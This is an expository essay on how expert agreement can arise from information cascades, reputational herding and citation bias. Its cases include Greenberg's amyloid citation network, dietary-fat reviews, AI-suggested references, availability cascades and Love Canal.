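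The doctors copied the model and not one another, so a secret ballot would not solve this problem. Using several models may not solve it either, if their developers trained them on similar data. Telling the doctors how much their colleagues rely on the model does help. Suppose the model is only as accurate as one set of records, and every earlier speaker has repeated its answer. A doctor whose own records point the other way then has equally strong evidence on each side, whether she has heard one yes or fifty, so she has no reason to abandon her records.

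### How concern for reputation produces agreement

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explained why managers might copy one another's investments and ignore good information of their own. In their model, managers care about how able they appear to future employers. Able managers tend to receive similar signals because those signals contain real information, whereas poor managers receive only noise. Disagreement between two managers therefore makes it more likely that at least one of them is poor.

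Suppose half of all forecasters are able. The able ones all see the same signal, which is right 80 percent of the time, and the rest see the result of a coin toss. No forecaster knows which kind she is. Yes and no are equally likely at the start, and the first forecaster sees a yes signal and reports it honestly. Once the truth comes out, observers judge how likely the second forecaster is to be able. The table shows their estimates if they believe that he also reported his signal honestly.

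| Second forecaster | Proves right | Proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first | 65% | 46% |
| Disagreed with the first | 53% | 13% |

A shared error harms the second forecaster's reputation only a little, because even able forecasters are sometimes misled together, but a lone error harms it much more. If his signal points to no, it cancels the first forecaster's yes, and he thinks the two answers are equally likely to be right. Saying no would leave him with an average reputation of 33 percent, compared with just over 55 percent for saying yes, so he says yes. Observers who understand this will learn nothing from his answer and still give him a 50 percent chance of being able, which is better than the 33 percent he would average by saying no.

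This kind of herding generally does not require able people's errors to be correlated. Scharfstein and Stein thought it did, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed otherwise in a comment on their paper. If able forecasters' signals are independent, the second forecaster's reputation is 62 percent if he proves right and 29 percent if he proves wrong, whatever the first one said. He is then indifferent between the answers only if he thinks them equally likely. If the starting odds had favoured yes by 55 to 45, he would expect a reputation of about 47 percent from saying yes and 43 percent from saying no. In a long enough sequence, somebody starts to herd for this reason, and correlated errors strengthen the tendency.

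Reputational herding can occur where a cascade would not. Suppose a treatment is worth prescribing only if it has at least a 60 percent chance of working. A doctor whose records cancel out his colleague's decision to prescribe it puts the chance at 50 percent, so he would refuse if he cared only about his patients. If able doctors tend to make the same errors, he may prescribe it anyway to protect his reputation. A cascade can also occur where reputational herding would not. If a 40 percent chance is enough to justify prescribing and doctors' errors are independent, a doctor who cares only about his patients prescribes the treatment whatever his records show, while one who cares only about his reputation has no reason to hide what they show. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that concern for reputation can therefore sometimes help a group share its evidence.

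### Career stage and reputation among financial analysts

Companies later announce the earnings that security analysts forecast, so researchers can compare analysts who were equally accurate but differed in how far they strayed from the consensus. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. When accuracy was equal, they were also more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often.

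Because the analysts compared were equally accurate, this is good evidence that employers punish young analysts for dissent itself. It is weaker evidence that fear of punishment explains their caution, because analysts were not randomly assigned to levels of experience, and experienced analysts may simply know more. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to be bold if they had more experience, but also if they had been more accurate in the past or worked for a larger broker. Dismissals alone would have left experienced analysts less bold than beginners, because removing bold beginners leaves fewer bold people to become experienced.

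A good reputation can also make people cautious, because they have more to lose. Graham (1999), in *Herding among Investment Newsletters*, found that newsletter writers were more likely to follow the recommendations of Value Line, a prominent newsletter, if they had a high reputation or low ability. So herding can be strongest among beginners in one profession and among established names in another, depending on who would lose most by being wrong alone. However, Jaffe and Mahoney (1999), in *The Performance of Investment Newsletters*, found little if any herding across newsletters, so the influence of one leader may not extend to the whole industry.

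In *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, Jiang and Verardo (2018) found that funds that tended to follow other institutions' trades earned over 2 percent a year less than funds that tended to trade against them. The gap was larger among managers with stronger career concerns. People who dissent despite having much to lose may be unusually well informed.

### What good identification looks like

None of these studies could repeat events with a different first speaker. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) came close to this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a design much like that of the later song experiment with language models. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 unknown songs to play, rate and download.

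Salganik and colleagues showed some participants only the names of songs and bands. They randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where participants also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and similar kinds of listener, and every song started with no downloads. If the songs' popularity varied more between worlds than between separate groups of listeners who saw no download counts, the visible counts must have caused the extra variation.

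They did differ by more, and popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among isolated listeners. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the most downloaded songs first, although people may also choose songs near the top of a list because they are easier to find. Quality still mattered. The songs that isolated listeners liked best never did very badly, and those they liked least never did extremely well, but songs in between could end up at almost any rank. Watts later described one that ranked 26th among isolated listeners, first in one world and 40th in another.

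Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) changed only the first vote on comments on a news site. MIT News reports that their experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. They randomly gave some comments an extra positive vote as soon as they appeared, gave others an extra negative vote and left the rest alone, so the quality of the comments was the same on average in each group. The next reader was 32 percent more likely to vote for a comment that had received the false positive vote, and these comments' final ratings were 25 percent higher on average. Readers tended to correct the false negative votes, so these had no lasting effect.

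The two experiments show that early choices can change what a group ends up favouring, but they do not show that anyone stopped using their own judgement. Salganik and colleagues describe their result as similar but not identical to an information cascade. The effects may be larger or smaller among experts. Muchnik and colleagues found that the effect depended on the topic and came partly from more people voting and partly from people changing their opinions.

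### Five tests for an expert majority

An observer of a real field can rarely randomise anything, but she can look for evidence of the same kind.

Speaking order can help distinguish a cascade from agreement based on shared evidence. In a cascade, disagreement comes early. If experts all rely on the same evidence and speak in random order, a dissenter is equally likely to be in any position. An observer can therefore check where the minority answers fall across several votes. She can also compare later answers with the first. If each expert's private evidence is right 60 percent of the time and undecided experts follow their own evidence, two experts who answer separately agree 52 percent of the time, but an expert in a cascade agrees with the first speaker 76 percent of the time.

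If randomly assigned speaking order strongly affects experts' answers, that counts against selection, a shared source or a shock before the vote as the cause of their agreement. The effect is equally consistent with a cascade, reputational herding and rewards for agreement. The test misleads if the chair calls first on the person who knows most, because her answer would match the others' even if nobody heard it. When an open letter gathers names over months, late signers may also have seen evidence that early signers had not.

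**Does agreement fall when earlier choices are hidden?** If people agree because they share evidence, were selected for similar views or used the same AI model, they will still agree in a secret ballot. If agreement falls, they were responding to one another in some way. An observer may be able to compare votes before and after a rule change, such as when American drug panels switched to simultaneous voting in 2007.

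To separate a cascade from reputational herding, an organiser can hide the voters' names but show the running count. People can then still learn from earlier choices, but no longer have to protect their reputations. To find out whether experts agree because they benefit from making the same choice as others, the organiser can ask what they think is true instead of what they would do. Hiding the votes is a weak test if everyone already knows what the majority thinks. If the organiser removes the discussion along with the votes, agreement may fall because people hear fewer arguments, even if there was no cascade.

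One test is whether the followers held the view before the leaders spoke. If a doctor's notes from January favour the treatment, a speech in March cannot have caused her opinion. The test can rule out a cascade that began with that speech, as well as a desire to please the speaker, but not selection or shared evidence, which both produce agreement before anyone speaks. To check for selection, the observer needs to know what the uninvited experts thought.

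Dated documents are better evidence of what experts used to think than recollections are, because people may wrongly remember that they agreed all along. Even an earlier opinion may have been copied from someone else. A doctor's earlier opinion may count as a separate judgement, but a vote she then cast in a cascade adds no further evidence.

One way to tell a cascade from other causes of agreement is to check whether the experts who agreed later offer evidence of their own. An expert who brings new data may still have been using her own judgement, particularly if she can say what result would have changed her mind. If they all cite the same trial, it helps to find out whether they read it before they formed an opinion. Identical wording or a shared mistake, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist, suggests a common source. Asking which AI models each person consulted is a more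 direct check.

People can easily find reasons for a decision after making it, so the observer should also ask when each follower obtained her evidence. An expert may have good evidence that she cannot easily describe, such as long experience with similar patients. Her failure to give evidence of her own therefore supports a cascade less strongly than original data would count against one.

One test for a cascade is whether a different first speaker would have produced a different majority. If separate groups with similar members and evidence settle on opposite answers, the common evidence cannot have been decisive, and neither can a shared source or a common shock, which would have pushed the groups the same way. Reputational herding or rewards for agreement could still explain the split, since each group might have settled on a different standard.

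Groups that reach the same answer provide much weaker evidence about whether a cascade occurred than groups that reach opposite answers. If each signal is right 60 percent of the time and the same rule for ties applies, two separate cascades settle on the same side 57 percent of the time, because each is more likely to be right than wrong. Eight separate cascades would all agree about 5 percent of the time. Opposite majorities can also mislead if the groups differ in training or had access to different evidence.

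### The tests applied to an invented panel

Suppose a medical society asks twelve doctors, in random order, whether a drug prevents migraine. The second doctor says no and the other eleven say yes. If each doctor's evidence is right 60 percent of the time and the answers are independent, the eleven-to-one vote has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, in favour of the drug.

A lone dissenter would be among the first three speakers a quarter of the time by chance, so the speaking order in this vote is weak evidence of a cascade. But in the society's earlier votes, 22 of the 30 minority answers came from the first three of twelve speakers, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance. The society then holds a secret ballot of forty other members chosen at random, and they split 23 to 17 in favour. If the spoken answers had been independent, a gap this large between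 the spoken vote and the ballot would have occurred by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

The first four speakers said yes, no, yes and yes, which is enough to start a cascade if undecided doctors follow their own evidence. Of the other eight, three had written favourable notes about the drug before the meeting, two had written unfavourable ones, and three had written nothing. Two of the three with favourable notes can describe patients of their own. The other six of the eight all cite a trial that the third speaker mentioned, and none has read it.

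The society convenes two more panels of twelve from the same membership. On one, the first speaker says no and the panel votes nine to three against the drug. On the other, members vote anonymously in turn, seeing only the running count, and end ten to two in favour. Shared evidence does not explain the opposite majorities, and the anonymous members agreed even though they had no reputation at stake and gained nothing by matching the majority. A cascade is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the agreement on the first panel.

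The observer can now replace the count of eleven to one with a likelihood ratio. The first four speakers give a net total of two yeses, and the notes of the other eight add one more, so the ratio is 1.5 cubed, or about 3.4. The two later panels settled on opposite sides and roughly cancel out. The secret ballot split 23 to 17, a net total of six yeses, which gives a ratio of about 11. If the members' evidence was independent, the combined evidence favours the drug by about 38 to 1, and most of that comes from the ballot.

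## Tracing a scientific consensus back to its first evidence

Six of the doctors on the invented migraine panel cited a trial that none of them had read. Something similar can happen in scientific literature through a citation cascade, in which a claim gains apparent support because papers cite earlier papers without adding evidence. Published papers are easier to investigate than spoken votes because each has a date and a reference list. A reader can follow the citations back to the papers that report data, then count the datasets instead of the papers.

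### The beta amyloid claim

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, back to its first evidence. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had described this as likely or established, and it guided research and treatment trials.

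Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and found 766 that might discuss beta amyloid or two closely related molecules in muscle disease. Of these, 242 discussed the claim that the molecules were abnormally present in patients' muscle. He separated the papers with primary data, meaning experiments on patients' muscle that addressed the claim, from reviews, animal and cell experiments, and other papers. He then collected the 675 citations that the papers gave for statements about the claim and marked each as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked 17 percent of the papers, including all those with primary data.

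The result was a claim-specific citation network, a map of which papers cited which on this one point. Greenberg also counted citation paths, chains in which each paper cites the next. Of the 220,609 paths, all but 56 supported the claim.

Many citation paths can lead back to very little evidence. Suppose a laboratory publishes one experiment and ten reviews follow, each citing the experiment and every earlier review. The first review adds one path back to the experiment, and each later review adds twice as many as the one before. The tenth adds 512, which brings the total to 1,023 paths to a single dataset.

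Greenberg used a method similar to a search engine's to find the ten most authoritative papers in the network. All ten supported the claim, but only four contained data on patients' muscle. Those four came from the same laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. None of the four reported how many fibres were affected, and the chemicals the laboratory used could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from the larger protein it comes from. The belief therefore rested on perhaps three datasets that could all have shared the same error.

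Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the laboratory that had published the four supportive papers. It had also found the related molecules in regenerating muscle in other diseases, so the molecules were not specific to this one.

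### How the support outgrew the data

Greenberg used the term "citation bias" for this neglect of contrary data. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers, about 23 times as many per paper as the six contrary ones. Nobody published a rebuttal of the contrary data. The supportive laboratory's own contrary papers were also neglected, so the bias seems to have been against the findings rather than rival researchers.

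People can neglect contrary data without meaning to. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop gives an example from her own work. In talks about children's language disorders, she regularly cited three twin studies that had found a strong genetic component. For a year or two she left out another study with very different results, although she knew them well and had worked with its authors. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature to write a review.

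Amplification is the growth of a claim's support through citations to papers that have no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations of the amyloid claim increased sevenfold, while supportive citation paths increased 777-fold. Reviews caused much of this growth. One review lay on 63 percent of all paths, and four reviews by a single research group lay on 95 percent. Anyone who learned the subject from those reviews would have found the supportive experiments and missed the others.

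Authors also turned a hypothesis into a fact by citation alone, which Greenberg called citation transmutation. One paper proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Twenty-seven papers made some version of this claim about timing, and nine of their 37 supporting citations were to papers that did not discuss timing.

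Some authors cited contrary data as if they were favourable. One study found neither beta amyloid nor its parent protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Within ten years, those three citations led to 7,848 supportive citation paths.

To see how much the neglect mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the equivalent contrary data available at the time. Five of the six contrary papers then became authorities. This is good evidence that citation bias produced the one-sided network, but showing that the claim was false would take experiments on muscle.

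Greenberg thought the belief might be an information cascade. Unlike the members of the hospital panel, most authors had no evidence of their own to set aside. Many may not have known about the contrary data, which no review mentioned. This helps explain why the belief was not fragile. In theory, one good public report can break a cascade, but hardly anyone passed on the public reports of contrary data.

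Some citation bias is common, so finding it is not enough to discredit a claim. *Selective citation in scientific literature* examined research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, and found that papers concluding it was harmful were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that did not. The imbalance can be much greater. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes 51 follow-up studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies heavily cited other supporters of the operation, but a paper questioning whether it worked received only two citations.

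### Repeating the trace on another claim

The observer should first write the claim as a sentence that data could contradict. "Beta amyloid is involved in myositis" is too vague, because almost any finding would fit it. If the claim has several parts, each needs its own trace. Greenberg's network covered the claim that the molecules were abnormally present in muscle. Even strong evidence of that would not show that they caused the injury.

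She should then search a database for the claim's key terms, because reference lists won't lead her to papers that nobody cites, and those may be the ones she most needs.

Next, she separates primary data from commentary by asking whether each paper reports observations that could have counted against the claim. Original experiments can fail this test. For example, several groups studied animals or cells they had altered to overproduce the amyloid protein or its precursor. These experiments may show what excess protein does, but they cannot show whether patients have an excess.

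A researcher tracing a consensus compares each citing sentence with what the cited paper reports, then marks the citation as supporting, critical or neutral. She also notes whether each author presents the claim as a hypothesis, as likely or as a fact. Sorting these notes by date shows when the wording became more confident and whether any new data had appeared by then.

Finally, she counts the independent original datasets for and against the claim. Papers on the same patients count as one dataset, and datasets that share a laboratory or a method may share its errors. She can then estimate a likelihood ratio from the datasets, as she would from the first few speakers on a panel. A single dataset may be enough if it is large and well designed.

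Two careful people could count different numbers of independent datasets. They might disagree over whether a review with one new patient contains primary data, or whether a few affected fibres in two of five patients support the claim. Greenberg acknowledged that the second case was open to interpretation. It is best for two people to code the papers separately, report how often they agreed, and recount with the disputed cases coded the other way. The trace is largely inconclusive if the recount changes the number of independent datasets a lot.

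A language model can do some of the coding, but its labels need checking. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, used one to label citations as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning earlier work. Its agreement with the majority of three human annotators was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model was given only the citing text, so it could not detect when an author had misreported a source.

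### Dietary fat and heart disease

Critics of the advice to eat less saturated fat have long argued that it spread through selective citation. In 1961 the American Heart Association recommended that heart attack survivors eat less saturated fat and somewhat more polyunsaturated fat. It reasoned that saturated fat raises blood cholesterol, which contributes to heart disease. No randomised trial had yet tested whether such a diet helped these patients. In the critics' view, the association settled the question early because it was an authority, and later authors repeated its answer and cited whatever agreed with it. Uffe Ravnskov reported in 1992 that supportive trials of cholesterol lowering received almost six times as many citations as other trials.

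In *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, Leng (2018) tested the charge with a version of Greenberg's method. The claim was that people who already have heart disease benefit from changing the fat in their diet. Four randomised trials from 1965 to 1968 met the criteria. In the Oslo trial, patients on the diet had fewer repeat heart attacks but no significant difference in total deaths, and the author thought the results favoured the diet. The researchers who ran the other three trials thought their results counted against it. Recent analyses that combine all four trials find no significant effect on heart attacks or deaths.

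Leng then examined 62 reviews published between 1969 and 1984, the year an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended a lower-fat diet for nearly everyone. The last column of the table gives each group's citations to the four trials as a share of the total if every review had cited all four.

| Review's view of the trial evidence | Number of reviews | Cited only the Oslo trial | Share of possible citations made |
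|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the diet | 28 | 23 | 33% |
| Neutral | 17 | 1 | 68% |
| Does not support the diet | 17 | 3 | 56% |

Reviewers therefore did cite selectively on this claim, but the evidence for a cascade is weaker. The number of unsupportive reviews rose from four in the first seven years to 13 in the next eight, whereas a cascade should have made dissent disappear. Leng also could not tell whether reviewers supported the diet because they knew of only one trial, or cited only that trial because they already supported the diet.

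Defenders of the consensus reply that other evidence supported it. Leng describes three lines of evidence from the 1950s: population studies had linked dietary fat to higher cholesterol, population studies had linked higher cholesterol to heart disease, and short experiments in hospital wards had suggested that saturated fat raised cholesterol and polyunsaturated fat lowered it. New data also came from cohort studies, which follow large groups of people over time, and from later trials. Unlike repeating a guideline, running a new cohort study adds evidence, even if the researchers already believe the guideline.

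This reply is a strong argument against the claim that the whole consensus was a cascade, but it does not show that the early dietary advice was well supported. Cohort studies can share the same confounding, as they did for hormone therapy. Leng cites a 2015 analysis which concluded that the trials available in 1984 did not support the panel's advice for either patients or healthy people. The early advice seems to have gone beyond the trial evidence, while the case for a link between cholesterol and heart disease rested on separate evidence. Leng warns against using these results to judge current dietary advice, because researchers have done much more work since the 1980s.

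The choice of claim and trials also affects the result. Leng left out a large Los Angeles trial, partly because reviewers generally thought it relevant only to people without heart disease. A trace of the broader claim that saturated fat causes heart disease would have to include that trial and might lead to a different conclusion.

### Premature consensus without copying

Scientists can also settle on the wrong answer when everyone sees all the data and nobody copies anyone else. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives an example with four medical researchers. Each can study either an established treatment, whose success rate they already know, or a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent, so only the last two test it. The new treatment is better, but both researchers get misleading results, each 1.5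 times as likely if it were worse. This happens 16 percent of the time.

After the four researchers share these results, their estimates fall to 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent. None of them now thinks the new treatment is better, so they all stop testing it, and studying the old one cannot reveal their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had not known her colleague's result, her estimate would have been 56 percent and she would have run another experiment.

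Sharing records protected the hospital panel because each doctor had her own records, whatever the others thought. But in Zollman's model, researchers get new evidence about a treatment only by working on it, so a run of unlucky results can lead them all to abandon it and stop producing evidence.

Zollman simulated small communities of scientists and found that those arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results, found the better treatment more often than those where everyone saw everything. The rings also took much longer, because both good and bad results spread slowly. In a 2010 version of the model, scientists who started with stronger opinions could have a similar effect, because they kept working on an option after others would have dropped it.

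*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) shows that these results hold only when learning is difficult. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent, so even a batch of 1,000 patients would point to the better treatment only about 52.5 percent of the time. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the new treatment's success rate to 51 percent, the ring's advantage among ten scientists fell below two percentage points. At a success rate of 52.5 percent, where a batch points to the better treatment about 94 percent of the time, the advantage disappeared.

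Larger communities also had less to gain from limiting communication. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment, and the fully connected community found it 99.1 percent of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, while the connected community took 20. The risk of settling too early is therefore greatest in a small field that studies small effects with little data. Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone can say which real fields meet these conditions, because the models leave out so much.

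Someone who suspects that a consensus formed too early can trace the history of the rejected option as well as the accepted one. If researchers dropped the rejected option after a few small studies and nobody has tested it since, their agreement is weak evidence against it, even if they all read the studies carefully.

### References suggested by AI

Researchers increasingly use language models to find references. Liu and colleagues tested six models on 1,746 recent papers about language technology. They removed sentences that contained citations and asked each model to write replacements with the same number of references. The works the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. Contrasting citations, which mark disagreement with earlier work, made up 19 percent of the human total but only 11 to 17 percent of the models'.

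The models' bias towards popular papers could make contrary evidence harder to find. It was especially strong where human authors were disagreeing with something, which is where they tended to cite newer and less well-known papers. However, the models also suggested papers by authors further outside the writer's circle of collaborators. That might help in a field like the one Greenberg studied, where one group's reviews dominated, but only if the suggestions included papers that few people cite.

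Other comparisons also suggest that models favour widely cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the references ten models suggested had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, while typical papers in the same fields had 50 to 100. This comparison overstates the models' effect, because human authors also prefer well-known papers. The evidence on age is mixed. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports earlier experiments in which models favoured recent work, but Liu and colleagues found that they favoured older work.

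Models may favour the same papers even without information about which are famous. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models random sets of 30 abstracts from a pool of 120 papers, with invented authors and no citation counts. Each model could cite at most ten papers from a set. The twelve papers each model cited most received 23 to 30 percent of its citations, compared with about 16 percent if it had chosen at random.

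Models from three companies favoured largely the same papers, and even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration. Authors who each consult a different model may therefore still be drawing on nearly the same source. Eight human experts who did part of the task showed no comparable shared preference, but one of them did most of that work. The result also depended on the limit of ten. In trials without a limit, the models cited most of the papers they saw, and their choices were no more concentrated than chance would produce.

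These experiments measure what models suggest. Authors can reject the suggestions, so it remains unclear whether published reference lists have become more concentrated. Relying on a model's suggestions to find contrary evidence when tracing a claim is still risky, because models tend to leave out papers with few citations, and Greenberg's six contrary papers had few.

### When a bandwagon is good evidence

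Scientists often converge on a method because it works. Greenberg accepted that many widely repeated claims rest on sound data, and that authors repeat them because they trust their colleagues' published judgement. In simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues, large communities that shared all their results almost always settled on the better option.

Models of conformity give less support to bandwagons, because people in them follow others partly just to agree. Zollman (2010), in *Social structure and the effects of conformity*, found that conformity makes a group more reliable in some circumstances. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) found that it generally makes accurate consensus harder to reach. Neither result counts against scientists who adopt a method because they have seen it succeed.

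An observer can ask whether the people who relied on a claim would have noticed if it were false. Suppose a thousand laboratories adopt a new way of detecting a virus, and all of them cite only the paper that introduced it. If they regularly test the method on samples they know to be infected or clean, their continued use is evidence that it works, even though a citation trace would find only one dataset. The researchers who engineered mice to overproduce amyloid precursor protein had no such check on the claim that patients' muscle contained too much of it, because their experiments could succeed whether or not the claim was true. Laboratories that tried a method and gave it up may never have published anything about it, so the observer should ask them too.

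## Examining public alarm about a risk

Public fears, unlike claims in scientific papers, come with no list of sources that a reader can trace back to data. Most people who worry about a waste dump or a pesticide have measured nothing themselves. They rely on neighbours, news reports and campaigners, who may be relying on one another. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain how a fear can spread this way until governments act on it, even if the evidence for it is no stronger than before.

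### How a fear feeds itself

People often judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. It saves effort, but it misleads people when some dangers get far more publicity than others. In 1996, American cars hit deer about 500,000 times, and 100 people died. The news media seldom mentioned these accidents but reported constantly on industrial waste. Kuran and Sunstein argue that if Americans fear waste dumps more than deer, it is because of this coverage.

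An availability cascade usually begins with a striking event, such as a chemical leak. Reporters and campaigners publicise it, and repetition makes it easy to recall. People notice that others are worried and take this as evidence of danger. As alarm spreads, doubters keep quiet to avoid seeming ignorant or callous, so the public hears fewer reasons for calm. Politicians then respond to what looks like a consensus, which gives reporters more to write about and makes the danger seem more credible.

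On the hospital panel, a doctor who said yes twice would add nothing the second time. In real life, people find a statement more believable just because they have heard it before, so one campaigner quoted in ten newspapers can have some of the effect of ten campaigners.

Kuran and Sunstein separate an informational part of the process, which changes what people believe, from a reputational part, which changes what they say. Suppose two residents claim that a canal is poisoning their street. A third doubts it but agrees aloud, because he does not want his neighbours to think him heartless. A fourth takes all three statements as evidence and becomes sincerely afraid, although she would have stayed calm if she had known about the third resident's doubts. He is protecting a reputation for caring, whereas forecasters who herd are protecting a reputation for ability.

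The two parts can also work against each other. If a powerful but untrustworthy lobbyist says a chemical is safe, listeners may believe him less but be more willing to repeat the claim in public, because he can reward them for doing so.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately start or steer these cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They choose which incidents to publicise, compare them to past disasters and shame anyone who disagrees. Many sincerely believe what they say. The same methods can suppress a fear, and companies that would have to pay for new safety rules have an incentive to use them.

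In a cascade, some people's alarm causes alarm in others. Sudden public fear can also come from a common shock, such as a disaster that millions watch on television, which may alarm each of them independently.

### Why silence can end suddenly

The resident who hides his doubts misreports what he knows. If he also backs an evacuation that he privately opposes, he falsifies his preference. Kuran used preference falsification to explain why communist governments in eastern Europe looked secure until shortly before they fell in 1989. In his threshold model, a person who disagrees with the prevailing view weighs the discomfort of pretending against the penalty for speaking out. The penalty falls as more people speak, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before she will.

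Suppose ten officials are considering a ban on a pesticide. Nine privately think the ban is unnecessary, and their thresholds (the number of others who must object before they will) are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The tenth supports the ban and will never object. Since nobody is willing to go first, nobody objects, and an outsider would think all ten support the ban.

Now suppose one of the officials with a threshold of 1 is about to retire and has less to lose, so her threshold falls to 0. She objects, and the other official with a threshold of 1 joins her. That makes two objectors, which brings in the official with a threshold of 2, and so on until nine of the ten have objected. None of them has learned anything new about the pesticide or changed their mind about it.

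Small differences in thresholds can greatly change the outcome. If the official with a threshold of 2 had needed three others to speak first, the objections would have stopped at two. Two groups with the same private opinions can therefore look almost unanimous on opposite sides, and the number of people who speak out is a poor guide to how many agree with them.

The nine officials who objected already held that opinion. If each had formed it from separate evidence, nine opinions to one would be strong evidence against the ban. In an information cascade, people follow earlier answers rather than their own information, so nine matching answers would be no stronger evidence than the first two.

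The objections are strong evidence only if the late speakers are sincere. Once most people object, supporters of the ban may start hiding their views. Kuran and Sunstein describe such a reversal over second-hand smoke. In the early 1970s, Americans who asked a smoker to move risked an angry reply, but by the late 1990s smokers risked ostracism if they called their smoke harmless.

### An experiment on hidden opinion in Saudi Arabia

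Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested whether correcting mistaken beliefs about other people's opinions changes behaviour. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and put them in sessions of 30 men from the same area of the city. The average participant knew 15 of the other 29.

In an anonymous survey, 87 percent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid them for accurate guesses about how many others in the session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low. They told a randomly chosen half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service.

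About 32 percent of the men who learned the true number chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who did not. All of the increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support. The effect was just as large among men who had supported women's work from the start, so persuasion does not explain it.

Three to five months later, the men reported whether their wives had looked for work. Among the wives of men who had learned the true number, about 16 percent had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent in the other group, and about 6 percent had been to an interview, compared with 1 percent. The study was too small to show whether more of them had found work.

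The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national survey of about 1,500 men. Some of the men saw a list of statements and said only how many they agreed with. Some lists included the statement about women's work and others did not, so the difference in the average count showed what share of men agreed with it. That share was 80 percent, close to the 82 percent who agreed when asked directly.

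A survey company then offered about 300 women a one-day interviewing job, which they could do from home or, for 20 percent more pay, outside it. Telling them about the 82 percent raised the share who chose to work outside the home from 18 to 33 percent.

The misperception may have arisen more because men didn't discuss the subject than because they misrepresented their views. Men who rarely discussed it with male friends and relatives misjudged those men's views badly, while men who often did were nearly right. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicated the underestimation among students at King Saud University, but found markedly different patterns when it asked how women's work affects the family. Anyone measuring hidden opinion should therefore ask about the exact claim in dispute.

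These experiments concern a social norm, and the men knew their own views on it better than anyone else did. On a question of fact, such as whether a chemical causes cancer, the view most people hold privately can be just as wrong as the one most people express publicly.

### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for a dollar. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses followed. After years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed in 1976, and officials traced an insecticide in Lake Ontario's fish partly to the site.

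Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. In early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed the findings but said the levels were not threatening. That June, a resident named Lois Gibbs read alarming stories in the local paper and began going door to door. In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and advised pregnant women and children under two to leave temporarily, which led other residents to ask why their own health mattered less. The governor, who was facing a close election, agreed to move 239 families, and President Carter declared a federal emergency.

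In early 1979, Congress heard about studies reporting very high rates of miscarriage and other illness. In May 1980, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that a study had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Someone had leaked the study before other scientists could review it. An expert panel set up by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious harm, but its conclusions had little effect. Residents took two EPA officials hostage that May, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year, Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the work.

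Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk. Reviewers discredited the 1979 illness data and the chromosome study. In 1982 the EPA analysed 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater and reported no evidence of contamination, and federal health officials found the emergency zone as habitable as comparison areas. State follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among residents.

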